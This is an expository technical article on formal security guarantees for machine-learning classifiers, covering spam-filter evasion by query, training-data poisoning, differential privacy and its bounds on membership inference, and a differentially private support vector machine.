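# Differential privacy and near-optimal evasion as formal security guarantees for learning systems

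## Attacks on a trained classifier and what a security guarantee must state

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes, such as spam or legitimate mail. Engineers usually build one by collecting training data, which consists of examples whose classes are already known, and running a learning algorithm that searches for the rule that best fits those examples. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such programs when someone wants them to fail. The field developed around spam filters and intrusion detectors, which faced real attackers from the start.

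Researchers developed exact measures of security early on for two attacks on a trained classifier. In the first, the attacker extracts facts about the training data. Differential privacy measures protection against this attack by bounding how much any single training record can change the probability of anything the learning algorithm releases. In the second, the attacker gets a harmful input past the classifier while keeping as much as possible of the input's value to the attacker. Near-optimal evasion measures how many trial inputs this takes. Both measures can be used to prove theorems about security, but the value of those theorems is limited by how well they describe the attacker.

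### A spam filter with two enemies

A mail provider might train a spam filter on its users' private mail. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied filters of this sort, using 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek extracted almost 290,000 yes-or-no features from the messages, such as whether a given word occurs. Their filters were linear, meaning that each filter assigned a weight to every feature, added up the weights of the features present in a message, and flagged the message if the sum exceeded a threshold.

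Suppose a filter uses four weighted words: "pills" (3), "cheap" (2), "meeting" (−2) and "agenda" (−2), with a threshold of 2. The message "cheap pills" scores 5, so the filter flags it.

The provider keeps the weights secret, but anyone can open an account, send mail to it and see what arrives. Each test shows whether the message was flagged, but not its score. Lowd and Meek call each test a membership query. They call flagged inputs positive instances and inputs that get through negative instances, so the spammer wants a negative instance.

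The spammer already has the message that sells best, and every change to it reduces sales. Misspelling "pills" removes its weight and lowers the score to 2, so the message gets through with one change. Adding "meeting" and "agenda" lowers the score to 1 but takes two changes. The misspelling is better if all changes cost the same, but the two added words are better if hiding the product's name costs three times as much as adding a word. The spammer's problem therefore depends on a cost function as well as on the filter. The quantity of interest is the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), which is the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through.

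The snoop wants to learn about the training mail, not to get messages past the filter. Suppose the snoop suspects that a certain user has been writing about a rare illness. If a word occurs in very few training messages, its weight depends on those few, so one user's mailbox can change it substantially. If the provider publishes the filter, the snoop can read the weight directly. Otherwise, the snoop can find a message that the filter barely flags, add the word, and see whether the label changes. This alone does not prove whose mail contained the word, but a snoop who already knows most of the other mail can narrow it down.

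### Kinds of attack, and the game they belong to

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. Influence is causative if the attacker alters the training data, and exploratory if the attacker only probes the trained classifier. An attack violates integrity when harmful inputs get through, availability when the classifier makes so many errors that it becomes useless, and privacy when the attacker obtains confidential information from it. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks, for which any error will do.

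Spam filters have been subject to most of the combinations. Adding innocent words to a sales pitch is an exploratory integrity attack. In what Huang and colleagues call a dictionary attack, the attacker mails the victim messages containing an entire vocabulary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it treats ordinary words in legitimate mail as signs of spam, and the user may well switch it off. This attack is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. It becomes targeted if a business guesses the wording of a rival's incoming orders and poisons only those words. Causative attacks can also be aimed at integrity. In one against a detector of abnormal network traffic, the attacker added junk traffic during training, raising the average load on the links by 10%, and could then get 28% of later attacks past the detector, compared with 3.67% before.

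In these terms, the spammer with one message to deliver mounts a targeted, exploratory attack on integrity. The snoop seeking one person's mail mounts a targeted, exploratory attack on privacy, but the attack becomes causative if the snoop also sends mail into the training set. The first version of the scheme, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), covered only integrity and availability, and privacy was added later.

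Huang and colleagues also set the contest out as a game:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, *H*.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data on which the classifier will later run, possibly knowing *H*.
3. The defender collects the training data, corrupted or not, and *H* produces a classifier *f* from it.
4. The classifier runs on the later data, corrupted or not, and the players compare its predictions with the true labels.

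The defender commits first, as in practice, where a provider deploys a filter and spammers then study it at leisure. In an exploratory attack, the attacker skips the step of corrupting the training data. The game suits the spammer well, since spam labeled "legitimate" is a wrong prediction and shows up in step 4. It doesn't suit the snoop, because a filter can classify every message correctly and still reveal what was in somebody's mailbox. Huang and colleagues call privacy violations qualitatively different and treat them separately from other violations. A guarantee against the snoop therefore needs a separate measure of harm.

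### What a formal guarantee has to fix

"The filter is secure" is neither true nor false until somebody says who the attacker is and what counts as winning.

A security guarantee must first state what the attacker knows. Computer security has long followed Kerckhoffs' Principle, from an 1883 essay on military ciphers, which holds that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they advise caution about assuming that the features are secret. They think it more reasonable to expect some secrecy for the training data, because providers often protect user data separately, although a spammer knows at least the spam he sent. The drawback of assuming a more knowledgeable attacker is that someone who knows the algorithm, the features and all the training data can rebuild the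 filter.

Differential privacy and near-optimal evasion make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Under differential privacy, the attacker may know the algorithm and every training message except one, and may have unlimited computing power; only the missing message and the algorithm's random numbers stay hidden. In Lowd and Meek's model of near-optimal evasion, the spammer knows the features and the penalty for each change, and has one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, but does not know the weights. A spammer who learns the weights needs no queries. Unlike differential privacy, a guarantee based on the number of queries therefore depends on the weights staying secret, and the provider loses it if they leak.

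A guarantee must also state what the attacker is allowed to do. Lowd and Meek let the spammer test any combination of features. Real spammers control the text of a message but not its route or arrival time, and they have to find an actual email that produces the features they want to test. Theorists usually call an attack efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. A method whose queries grow as the square of that number meets this definition, but with 290,000 features it needs about 84 billion test messages. A provider therefore learns much more from the number of queries than from the word "efficient".

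The measure of success is easy to get wrong, as an example in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) shows. Suppose a provider publishes one message, chosen at random from a collection of *n*, along with its position in the list. If one message in the collection is changed, the chance that anyone could notice is only 1/*n*, or one in 500,000 for a collection the size of the Hotmail one. By the usual statistical distance between two distributions, this scheme looks very private, even though every possible publication exposes somebody's message in full. That distance hides the harm because it averages over outcomes, so Dwork and colleagues instead bound how much changing one message can change the probability of each single outcome.

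In the theory, a spammer succeeds by finding a message whose cost is within a chosen factor of the MAC. Huang and colleagues point out that a real spammer can stop at any message whose cost is low enough. A proof that near-optimal messages are hard to find therefore does not rule out quickly finding a worse message that still makes money.

Finally, a security guarantee must state its bound and, most importantly, which cases the bound covers. Dwork and colleagues' definition must hold for every adversary and every possible output, including adversaries nobody has thought of. Similarly, a useful lower bound on the spammer's queries must apply to every search method the spammer could use, not just the best published one.

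Testing cannot supply that range. Huang and colleagues tried a defence against dictionary attacks that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes it substantially worse on a set of known examples. The defence rejected every attack message built from any of three dictionaries. The share of legitimate mail the filter classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, while the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%. These results are good, but they cover only three dictionaries. An attacker who knows about the check might send messages that each do slightly too little damage to be rejected. A similarly gradual attack worked against the network detector, even though the experimenters removed every anomaly it had caught before each weekly retraining. The attacker added a little more junk traffic every week, and the detector classified most of it as normal,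 so that traffic stayed in the data used for retraining.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) recounts how spammers began putting text into images in 2005, after filters had learned to read text. Providers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added speckled backgrounds like the ones websites use to keep out bots. Biggio and Roli want designers to simulate attacks before deployment, including attacks by someone who knows everything about the system. This is better than waiting for real attacks. They describe the damage found in the full-knowledge case as an empirical upper bound, which is fair for attackers who know less and try the same things. But a cleverer attack can do more damage, and the simulation cannot rule one out.

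A proof has the opposite weakness. It covers every attacker who fits the description and nobody else.

### How the two measures came together

The measures arose a year apart, from people working on different problems. Lowd and Meek were responding to Dalvi and colleagues, who had computed a spammer's best strategy assuming the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek thought this assumption unrealistic and asked how much a spammer could learn by experiment. They granted that solving spammers' problems might look counterproductive, but argued that nobody could fix classifiers' weaknesses without first learning what they were. They hoped for classifiers "provably difficult to reverse engineer for any adversary", but proved that linear classifiers are easy to reverse engineer in several important cases.

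Dwork and colleagues considered a trusted server that holds sensitive records and answers statistical questions about them. They proposed adding random noise to each answer, in proportion to how much one record could change it. They called the resulting property ε-indistinguishability, and the name differential privacy came into use soon afterwards. Although their work was not about classifiers, the definition applies unchanged to a trained classifier, because it is also computed from records.

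A group centred on Berkeley then worked on both problems. By 2011 its members had built differentially private versions of the support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm, and had extended Lowd and Meek's theory from linear classifiers to a much broader family. Huang and colleagues covered both lines of work in one paper, under the taxonomy described above. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), a book by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, keeps this arrangement. Its part on exploratory attacks has two chapters, one on private support vector machines and one on near-optimal evasion.

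In 2011, the classification of attacks connected differential privacy and near-optimal evasion, but no theorem did. The only apparent technical link was randomness. Noise demonstrably protects privacy, and Huang and colleagues suspected that it might also hinder evasion, but they knew of few positive results and could not say whether randomised classifiers force an attacker to make more queries.

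### Who benefits from a theorem

A defender builds differential privacy into a system by adding noise somewhere in the training. The defender sets the strength of the noise through a parameter that Dwork and colleagues describe as "chosen by policy", and obtains a proof that covers every adversary within the definition. Near-optimal evasion gives the defender no such parameter to set. It measures how hard it is for a spammer to evade a given family of filters. The algorithms in this literature are attacks, so a proof that a modest number of queries is enough also shows the spammer how to evade the filter. Only the lower bounds, which prove that every possible method needs a great many queries, offer protection, and Huang and colleagues accept those as significant evidence of security.

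Impossibility results likewise constrain the provider in privacy but the spammer in evasion. A provider cannot have a filter that is both extremely private and extremely accurate, but it would like as many limits on evasion as possible. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence against evasion. In *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) still found only limited research on learning methods with provable robustness of any kind.

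## Differential privacy: definition and what it bounds

Differential privacy is a property of calculations on data, which researchers call mechanisms. A mechanism takes a dataset and, with some randomness, releases something computed from it, such as a number, a table or a trained classifier. For example, a snoop who reads a published spam filter sees the result of a calculation on other people's mail.

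Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A mechanism *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that the mechanism, run on *D*, gives an output in *S*. The data are fixed, so all the randomness comes from the mechanism. The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small slack. When δ = 0, the property is called pure differential privacy, and the ratio lies between e^−ε and e^ε because *D* and *D′* can be swapped. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%. At ε = 1, one record can multiply that probability by up to 2.7.

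"Differ in one record" has two meanings in the literature. Some writers replace one record with another, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed, while others add or remove a record. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a mechanism with a given ε under add-or-remove may have twice that ε under replacement. This section uses replacement. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* that the US Census Bureau also used replacement to interpret its guarantees for 2020, because it had already published the exact population.

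Survey researchers were using a differentially private mechanism in 1965, four decades before differential privacy was defined. Each respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question tosses a coin in secret. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads a second toss decides the answer. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and anyone else says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Cyffers (2025) notes in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that this value was enough to win respondents' trust.

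A differentially private procedure must use some randomness unless its output is the same for every dataset. If a deterministic procedure gives different outputs on two datasets, changing one dataset into the other a record at a time must change the output at some step. The probability of the old output then drops from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows. Dwork and colleagues point out that ε also cannot be negligible. If ε is far below 1/*n* for a dataset of *n* records, even replacing every record barely changes the output distribution, so the output is useless.

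### Adding noise to a mean

Suppose the mail provider wants to publish the mean of *n* users' numbers, each between 0 and 1, such as the share of a user's messages that mention an illness. Replacing one user's number changes the mean by at most 1/*n*. This largest possible change is called the sensitivity of the mean.

The Laplace mechanism, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, adds random noise whose scale *b* is the sensitivity divided by ε, here 1/(*n*ε). The noise has density

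h(y) = (1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b)

This curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides, with a standard deviation of about 1.4*b*.

To see why the mechanism is private, write *f*(*D*) for the true mean and pick any value *t* that the provider might publish. The density at *t* is h(t − f(D)) on one dataset and h(t − f(D′)) on its neighbour. Dividing the first by the second gives

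exp[(|t − f(D′)| − |t − f(D)|) / b]

The two distances in the exponent differ by at most the gap between the two means, which is at most 1/*n*. Dividing 1/*n* by *b* gives ε, so the ratio is at most e^ε at every *t*. Integrating over any set of outputs then gives the definition with δ = 0.

With 1,000 users, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 at ε = 1 and 0.014 at ε = 0.1. If the users are a random sample from a larger population, sampling alone gives the mean a standard deviation of up to 0.016, so even the noise at ε = 0.1 may add no more error than sampling does. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, whereas sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so privacy reduces accuracy less in large datasets.

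The survey technique is much less accurate. If 1,000 users each randomise a yes-or-no answer at ε = 1 before sending it, the estimated share of yes answers has a standard deviation of about 0.03, roughly twenty times that of the Laplace mechanism. The advantage is that users don't have to trust the provider with their true answers.

### What the slack allows

Mechanisms that add Gaussian noise need a nonzero δ. Gaussian tails fall so steeply that, far enough out, the ratio of an output's probability densities under two neighbouring datasets exceeds any fixed e^ε, although such outputs almost never occur.

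It is tempting to read δ as the probability of an output whose ratio exceeds e^ε. Kifer and colleagues warn that this common reading is wrong. An output whose ratio is only a hair above e^ε uses up very little of δ, so such outputs can be frequent. A similar statement does hold for twice the ε. Let *B* be the set of outputs that are more than e^(2ε) times as likely on *D* as on *D′*. The definition gives

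Pr[M(D) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ B] + δ ≤ e^−ε × Pr[M(D) ∈ B] + δ

and so the probability of landing in *B* is at most δ/(1 − e^−ε). At ε = 1 that is about 1.6δ.

The definition doesn't limit how bad the rare outputs may be. A mechanism that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies it with ε = 0. So does publishing one of *n* messages in full, chosen at random, with δ = 1/*n*. A meaningful guarantee therefore needs δ far below 1/*n*. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, calculate that δ should be less than about ε²/*n*, or two in a million for 500,000 records and ε = 1.

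### The attacker's error rates

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Alice's record was in the training data. This task is called membership inference, and it has nothing to do with the membership queries that a spammer sends to a filter. Let *D* contain Alice's record and let *D′* have someone else's in its place. The attacker looks at the output and decides "Alice was in" whenever it falls in some set *S*. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance of saying so when she was in, Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance of saying so when she wasn't, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these names into the definition gives

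TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the outputs outside *S*, with the datasets swapped, gives another limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − FPR − δ)

The lower of the two limits applies to the attacker. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove the converse in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*. If every test on every pair of neighbours obeys both limits, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so the limits on tests are equivalent to the original definition.

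The table gives the limits for δ = 0. Its last column shows how sure an attacker who starts at even odds can become.

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.001% FPR | Highest belief from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.0011% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0027% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.0074% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.055% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.0% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1 or below, the attacker does little better than random guessing. At ε = 8 and 1% false positives, the guarantee barely limits the attacker. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an attacker who has two candidate records for the victim and makes both kinds of error equally often. The definition then guarantees an error rate of at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1 but only 0.7% at ε = 5.

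Yet ε = 8 still restricts an attacker who can tolerate very few false alarms. Someone searching for 1,000 members among a million people would make almost 10,000 false accusations at a 1% false-positive rate. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten, and ε = 8 then limits the attack to identifying about 30 of the 1,000 members. This protects the other 970, but accusations against the 30 would be credible because three out of four accusations would be correct.

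Kasiviswanathan and Smith are wary of interpreting differential privacy in terms of tests. The scheme that publishes one random message also satisfies TPR ≤ FPR + 1/*n*, and the two guarantees sound alike in words because under both, the attacker accuses Alice about equally often whether or not her data was included. Differential privacy is different because of its limits at low false-positive rates. If the attacker never makes a false accusation, pure differential privacy forces the true-positive rate to zero as well, while the publishing scheme still exposes someone every time.

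All these figures are upper bounds that hold for every mechanism with a given ε, including one designed to expose Alice as much as ε allows. A particular mechanism may protect her better. For the redistricting data from the 2020 US census, Kifer and colleagues simulated the best possible test and found a true-positive rate of 49% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The upper bound for any mechanism with the census's privacy setting, which uses a variant of the definition, was 70%.

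### What the attacker may come to believe

Differential privacy also limits how much an output can change an attacker's belief about which of the two datasets produced it. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the output equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the output's probabilities on the two datasets. When δ = 0, that ratio is between e^(−ε) and e^ε. At ε = 1, even odds (a belief of 50%) can rise to at most about 2.7 to 1 (73%) or fall to about 1 to 2.7 (27%).

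When ε is large, how certain an attacker can become depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. At ε = 8, an attacker who began at even odds can become almost certain, but one who began at 1 in 100,000 can get no further than 2.9%. Cyffers gives the example of people reporting their favourite among 3,790 emoji, with answers randomised so that three-quarters are true. This gives an ε of about 9.3, which most specialists would call a weak guarantee. Someone with no prior idea of a person's favourite will believe the reported emoji with 75% confidence, just as in the coin-toss survey, where ε was 1.1. But someone who had already narrowed it down to two emoji, and sees one of them reported, can be almost certain. Cyffers takes the example as a sign that worst-case intuitions are often too pessimistic. That is fair for attackers with no prior knowledge, but a provider can seldom be sure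 that its attackers have none.

So far the attacker has known everything except Alice's record. If an attacker may instead be unsure about everyone, no useful mechanism can guarantee that its output will hardly change the attacker's beliefs about Alice. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of an insurer that reads a study linking smoking to lung disease and raises the premiums of all smokers. The insurer has learned something about Alice, who smokes, even if she did not take part in the study.

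The guarantee that does hold compares what an attacker concludes when the mechanism uses Alice's record with what they would conclude if it used a random substitute, drawn from the distribution they would assign to her record if they knew everyone else's. Kifer and colleagues prove that, for any prior beliefs and any output, the probability the attacker assigns to any statement about the contents of her record differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^ε. The bound does not limit what the attacker could infer from other people alone, for instance from relatives whose records resemble hers.

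### Using an output again, and running the mechanism again

Differential privacy survives any further processing of the output. Let *g* be any function of what the mechanism releases, and let *T* be the set of outputs that *g* sends into *S*. Then

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

If *g* is randomized, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of its own randomness, and averaging over those outcomes completes the proof. This requires only that *g* has no other access to the data.

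If the provider trains a filter with a private mechanism and releases its weights, every label the filter assigns is a function of those weights. The snoop can test a billion messages, or analyze the weights with any amount of computing power, and the limit stays at ε. The number of queries, which mattered so much for the spammer, therefore makes no difference to this limit.

Each fresh run of a mechanism on the same data weakens the privacy guarantee. Suppose *M*₁ has parameter ε₁, *M*₂ has ε₂, and their random choices are independent. The probability of seeing outputs *a* and *b* is Pr[M₁(D) = a] × Pr[M₂(D) = b]. Changing one record multiplies the first factor by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). This bound holds even if the attacker chooses the second mechanism after seeing *a*, because every mechanism on offer satisfies the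 ε₂ limit. After *m* runs at ε each, the combined limit is *m*ε, and any slacks also add up. A provider that retrains its filter every week on the same mail, at ε = 0.1 each time, reaches a total of 5.2 after a year.

The sum is a worst case, and long series of runs usually leak less. If the same person answers the embarrassing question twice, with new coins each time, the probability of two yeses is 9/16 when the true answer is yes and 1/16 when it is no. That pair of answers leaks the full 2ε. But with probability 6/16 the two answers contradict each other and give the attacker no information.

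Allowing a little extra δ lets the accounting ignore the rare series in which nearly every run points the same way. Kairouz and colleagues restate a formula from 2010 for the total after *m* runs of a pure mechanism:

total ε = mε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2m ln(1/δ))

For 100 runs at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a total ε of 6.3, while simple addition gives 10. Kairouz and colleagues' own theorem gives the exact worst case, about 4.8. For ten runs, the formula gives 1.8, which is worse than the plain sum of 1. Over many runs, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, *m*, as long as ε√*m* is small.

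The guarantee also weakens as the number of related records grows. A dataset can be turned into one that differs in *k* records by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so *k* changes multiply it by at most e^(*k*ε). If the provider counts each message as a record and sets ε = 0.1, a user with 200 messages in the training data has a guarantee of only ε = 20, which is worthless. Counting a user's whole mailbox as one record avoids the problem, but the mechanism then needs more noise. The square-root saving does not apply to groups, because it relies on privacy losses partly cancelling across runs. In a single run of the Laplace mechanism, *k* altered records can all shift the mean in the same direction.

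### An attacker who knows every record but one

The definition allows for an attacker who lacks only one record, and Huang and colleagues describe how that attacker would try to find it. The same attacker appears two years earlier in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, by Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009). The attack uses brute force:

1. For each possible value of the missing record, the attacker completes the dataset and simulates the mechanism to learn how its responses would be distributed.
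2. The attacker queries the real mechanism many times and records how its responses are distributed.
3. The attacker picks the value whose simulated distribution fits best.

Huang and colleagues write that such an attacker "cannot learn any additional information" about the missing record from a sublinear number of responses (one that grows more slowly than *n*). They add that the attack fails with high probability when ε is "sufficiently small".

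The Laplace mechanism provides a simple test of this. Suppose there are a million users, ε = 0.1, and the missing number is either 0 or 1. Multiplying each response by *n* turns it into a noisy sum, so the attacker must tell apart two sums that differ by 1, through noise of scale 10, regardless of the dataset's size. After one response, the attacker's best guess is right 52.4% of the time, just under the ceiling of 52.5%. After 1,000 responses, comparing their average with the two candidate sums gives the right answer 87% of the time, and using the median raises that to about 94%. After 10,000 responses, which is 1% of *n*, the average gives the right answer 99.98% of the time.

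The claim therefore depends on its proviso, and it fails if ε stays fixed while *n* grows. Composition shows how small ε has to be. If ε is 1/*n*, the simple sum *m*ε stays negligible for any sublinear *m*, but the noise added to the mean is as large as the whole range from 0 to 1. If ε is 1/√*n*, the sharper accounting gives a total of about √(*m*/*n*), which also vanishes when *m* is sublinear, and the noise is about as large as ordinary sampling error, which a provider can tolerate. For a million users this means ε = 0.001, and an attacker who sees 10,000 responses can do barely better than a coin toss. Dwork and colleagues describe earlier research that combined a sublinear cap on queries with noise below the sampling error, and Huang and colleagues may have had that setting in mind.

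The attack fails at its second step against a released classifier. Every query returns a label computed from the same weights, so the attacker sees only one output of the training mechanism, no matter how many queries they make.

Huang and colleagues also consider an attacker who chooses the other *n* − 1 records instead of just knowing them, for example by flooding the training set with mail. Choosing the records gives the attacker no added advantage in any one run, because the definition already covers every possible choice of them.

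### k-anonymity and secure computation

An older approach to privacy sets a condition on the published table instead of the process that produced it. A table is *k*-anonymous if every person in it shares the identifying details, such as age and postcode, with at least *k* − 1 others. This makes it harder to single people out by those details, a real danger given Latanya Sweeney's finding, cited by Cyffers, that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to identify 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census. But *k*-anonymity does not limit what an attacker can infer about people in the same group. If they all have the same illness, the table reveals it for each of them.

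K-anonymity also lacks a composition theorem. Suppose two hospitals each publish a 3-anonymous table, and a neighbour knows that Alice visited both. At the first hospital, the three patients who match her details have asthma, diabetes and epilepsy. At the second, they have epilepsy, gout and migraine. If Alice has only one illness, the neighbour can infer that it is epilepsy, even though each table is 3-anonymous. If each hospital had used an ε-differentially private mechanism instead, the two releases together would have been 2ε-differentially private, even without any coordination between the hospitals.

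Secure multiparty computation solves a different problem from differential privacy. It lets several parties compute a result from their pooled data without showing the data to one another. Two hospitals could use it to train a joint classifier without seeing each other's patient records. But the resulting classifier is the same one they would have got by pooling the records openly, and Huang and colleagues note that it does not protect the privacy of the training data. If the output is an exact sum, anyone who knows all the records but one can find the last by subtraction. The parties can combine the two techniques by adding the noise for differential privacy inside the secure computation and releasing only the noisy result.

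## A private support vector machine: noise, accuracy and an impossibility result

Limiting how much one record can change a trained classifier is harder than doing so for a mean, because the classifier's weights come from an optimisation in which every record can affect every weight. Rubinstein and colleagues found such a limit for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier popular in spam filtering and malware detection, and used it to build a private version. They also proved that a private SVM cannot match the ordinary one too closely.

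### Why the usual form exposes its training records

An SVM labels an input by the sign of a score. Training starts from *n* records, each an input *x* with a label *y* of +1 or −1. A feature map φ turns each input into a list of *F* numbers, and the score is the weighted sum w·φ(x). Training picks the weights *w* that minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) × Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·φ(xᵢ))

The first term keeps the weights small. The second adds up the hinge loss over the training records. A record's loss is zero if its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise equals the amount by which the score falls short of that threshold. The user chooses the constant *C*, and a larger *C* makes the weights fit the training records more tightly.

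Many SVMs never compute φ at all. They use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the product φ(x)·φ(x′) directly. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), for example, is near 1 for similar inputs and near 0 for distant ones. The best weights are always a combination of the training records' features, so the score can take the form

f(x) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Using this formula requires both the coefficients aᵢ and the records xᵢ. Records that are correctly classified and lie outside the margin have a coefficient of zero, so they are not needed. The rest, called support vectors, must be published with the classifier. A provider that publishes a kernel spam filter in this form therefore publishes the feature values of some of its users' messages. Adding noise to the coefficients does not protect these records, because they must still be published.

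If *F* is finite, the provider can release the weights alone. This hides the records from a casual reader but doesn't guarantee their privacy. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) sketches how someone who knows all but one record could adjust a guess at the missing one until an SVM trained with it matches the published weights. At the time, nobody had carried out a practical attack of this kind on an SVM.

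### How far one record can move the weights

Learning theorists had already studied algorithmic stability, which is how much a classifier changes when one training record changes, because stable methods tend to do well on new data. Rubinstein and colleagues adapted a stability proof to bound the sensitivity of the weights.

Let *w* be the best weights for a dataset and *w′* the best weights after someone replaces the last record. Write gᵢ(w) for the gradient of record *i*'s hinge loss. At a minimum the gradient of the whole expression is zero, so *w* equals −(C/n) times the sum of the gᵢ(w), and the same holds for *w′* with its own records. The bound then takes four steps:

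1. Subtract the two equations and multiply both sides by (w − w′). The left side becomes ‖w − w′‖².
2. On the right, each of the *n* − 1 shared records contributes zero or less, because the slope of a convex function never falls as one moves forward.
3. That leaves the old last record and the new one. The hinge loss has a slope of at most 1, and if every feature list has length at most *B*, each of the two contributes at most (CB/n) × ‖w − w′‖.
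4. Dividing by ‖w − w′‖ gives ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2CB/n.

Rubinstein and colleagues derive their bound using an auxiliary function, which loses a factor of two and gives 4CB/n. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, independently reached the tighter bound for smooth losses. The looser bound reduces accuracy but not privacy, and the figures below use it because Rubinstein and colleagues' mechanism does.

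The Laplace mechanism needs the sum of the absolute changes in the *F* weights, called the L1 norm, which is at most √F times the length of the change. One record therefore moves the weights by at most 4CB√F/n in L1 norm. Adding independent Laplace noise of scale

λ = 4CB√F/(εn)

to each weight makes the released SVM ε-differentially private. The noise shrinks as records accumulate, and grows with *C* because a tighter fit gives each record more influence.

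### What the noise does to the scores

Rubinstein and colleagues ask for more than a low error rate. They call a private SVM useful, with closeness α and failure probability η, if for every dataset its scores stay within α of the ordinary SVM's scores with probability at least 1 − η. This must hold for all inputs in a chosen region at once. If no single feature exceeds Φ in size, their mechanism achieves

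α = 2Φλ × (F ln 2 + ln(1/η))

The proof bounds the error in a score by Φ times the sum of the absolute noise values. Each of these *F* values follows an exponential distribution, so a standard tail bound limits their sum.

If there are 100 features, each at most 0.1 in size, then *B* = 1. For 10,000 records, *C* = 1 and ε = 1, the noise has scale 0.004. With 95% probability, every score is within about 0.058 of the non-private machine's. The error at any one input is usually far smaller, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0057, because the 0.058 bound covers all inputs at once.

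At *C* = 100 the noise rises to 0.4 and the guaranteed closeness loosens to 5.8, which is useless for a machine trained towards scores of 1 and −1. The scores also grow with *C*, but no faster than √(2C) once *C* exceeds 2, so the noise eventually exceeds them.

A value of *C* near 100 is reasonable for 10,000 records. *C* should grow roughly as √n if an SVM is to approach the best possible classifier as data accumulate, whatever the data look like. If *C* equals √n exactly, the noise falls back to 0.004 only at a hundred million records.

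The theorem is also limited because it compares the private SVM with an ordinary one trained at the same *C*, which may itself be inaccurate. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested a non-private SVM with a slightly smoothed hinge loss on Adult, a dataset of about 45,000 people in which the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. About a quarter do, so always answering "no" is wrong about 25% of the time. The SVM was wrong 15.2% of the time at *C* = 10 million but 24.8% at *C* ≈ 32. At small *C*, where the theorem's accuracy guarantee is strongest, a private SVM may therefore closely match an ordinary one that is barely more accurate than always answering "no".

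### Kernels with infinitely many features

The Gaussian kernel corresponds to a feature map with infinitely many features, so there is no finite list of weights to release. The classifier's only finite form contains the support vectors. Rubinstein and colleagues avoid this problem by using random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht had devised to speed up training on large datasets.

The method works for any kernel that depends only on the difference x − x′. The Fourier transform of such a kernel, suitably scaled, is a probability distribution. For the Gaussian kernel it is a normal distribution, which widens as the kernel narrows. The provider draws *m* random vectors ρ₁, …, ρₘ from this distribution and gives each input 2*m* new features, cos(ρⱼ·x)/√m and sin(ρⱼ·x)/√m for each *j*. Since cos *a* cos *b* + sin *a* sin *b* = cos(*a* − *b*), the inner product of the new feature vectors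 for x and x′ is the average of cos(ρⱼ·(x − x′)) over *j*, which approaches k(x, x′) as *m* grows.
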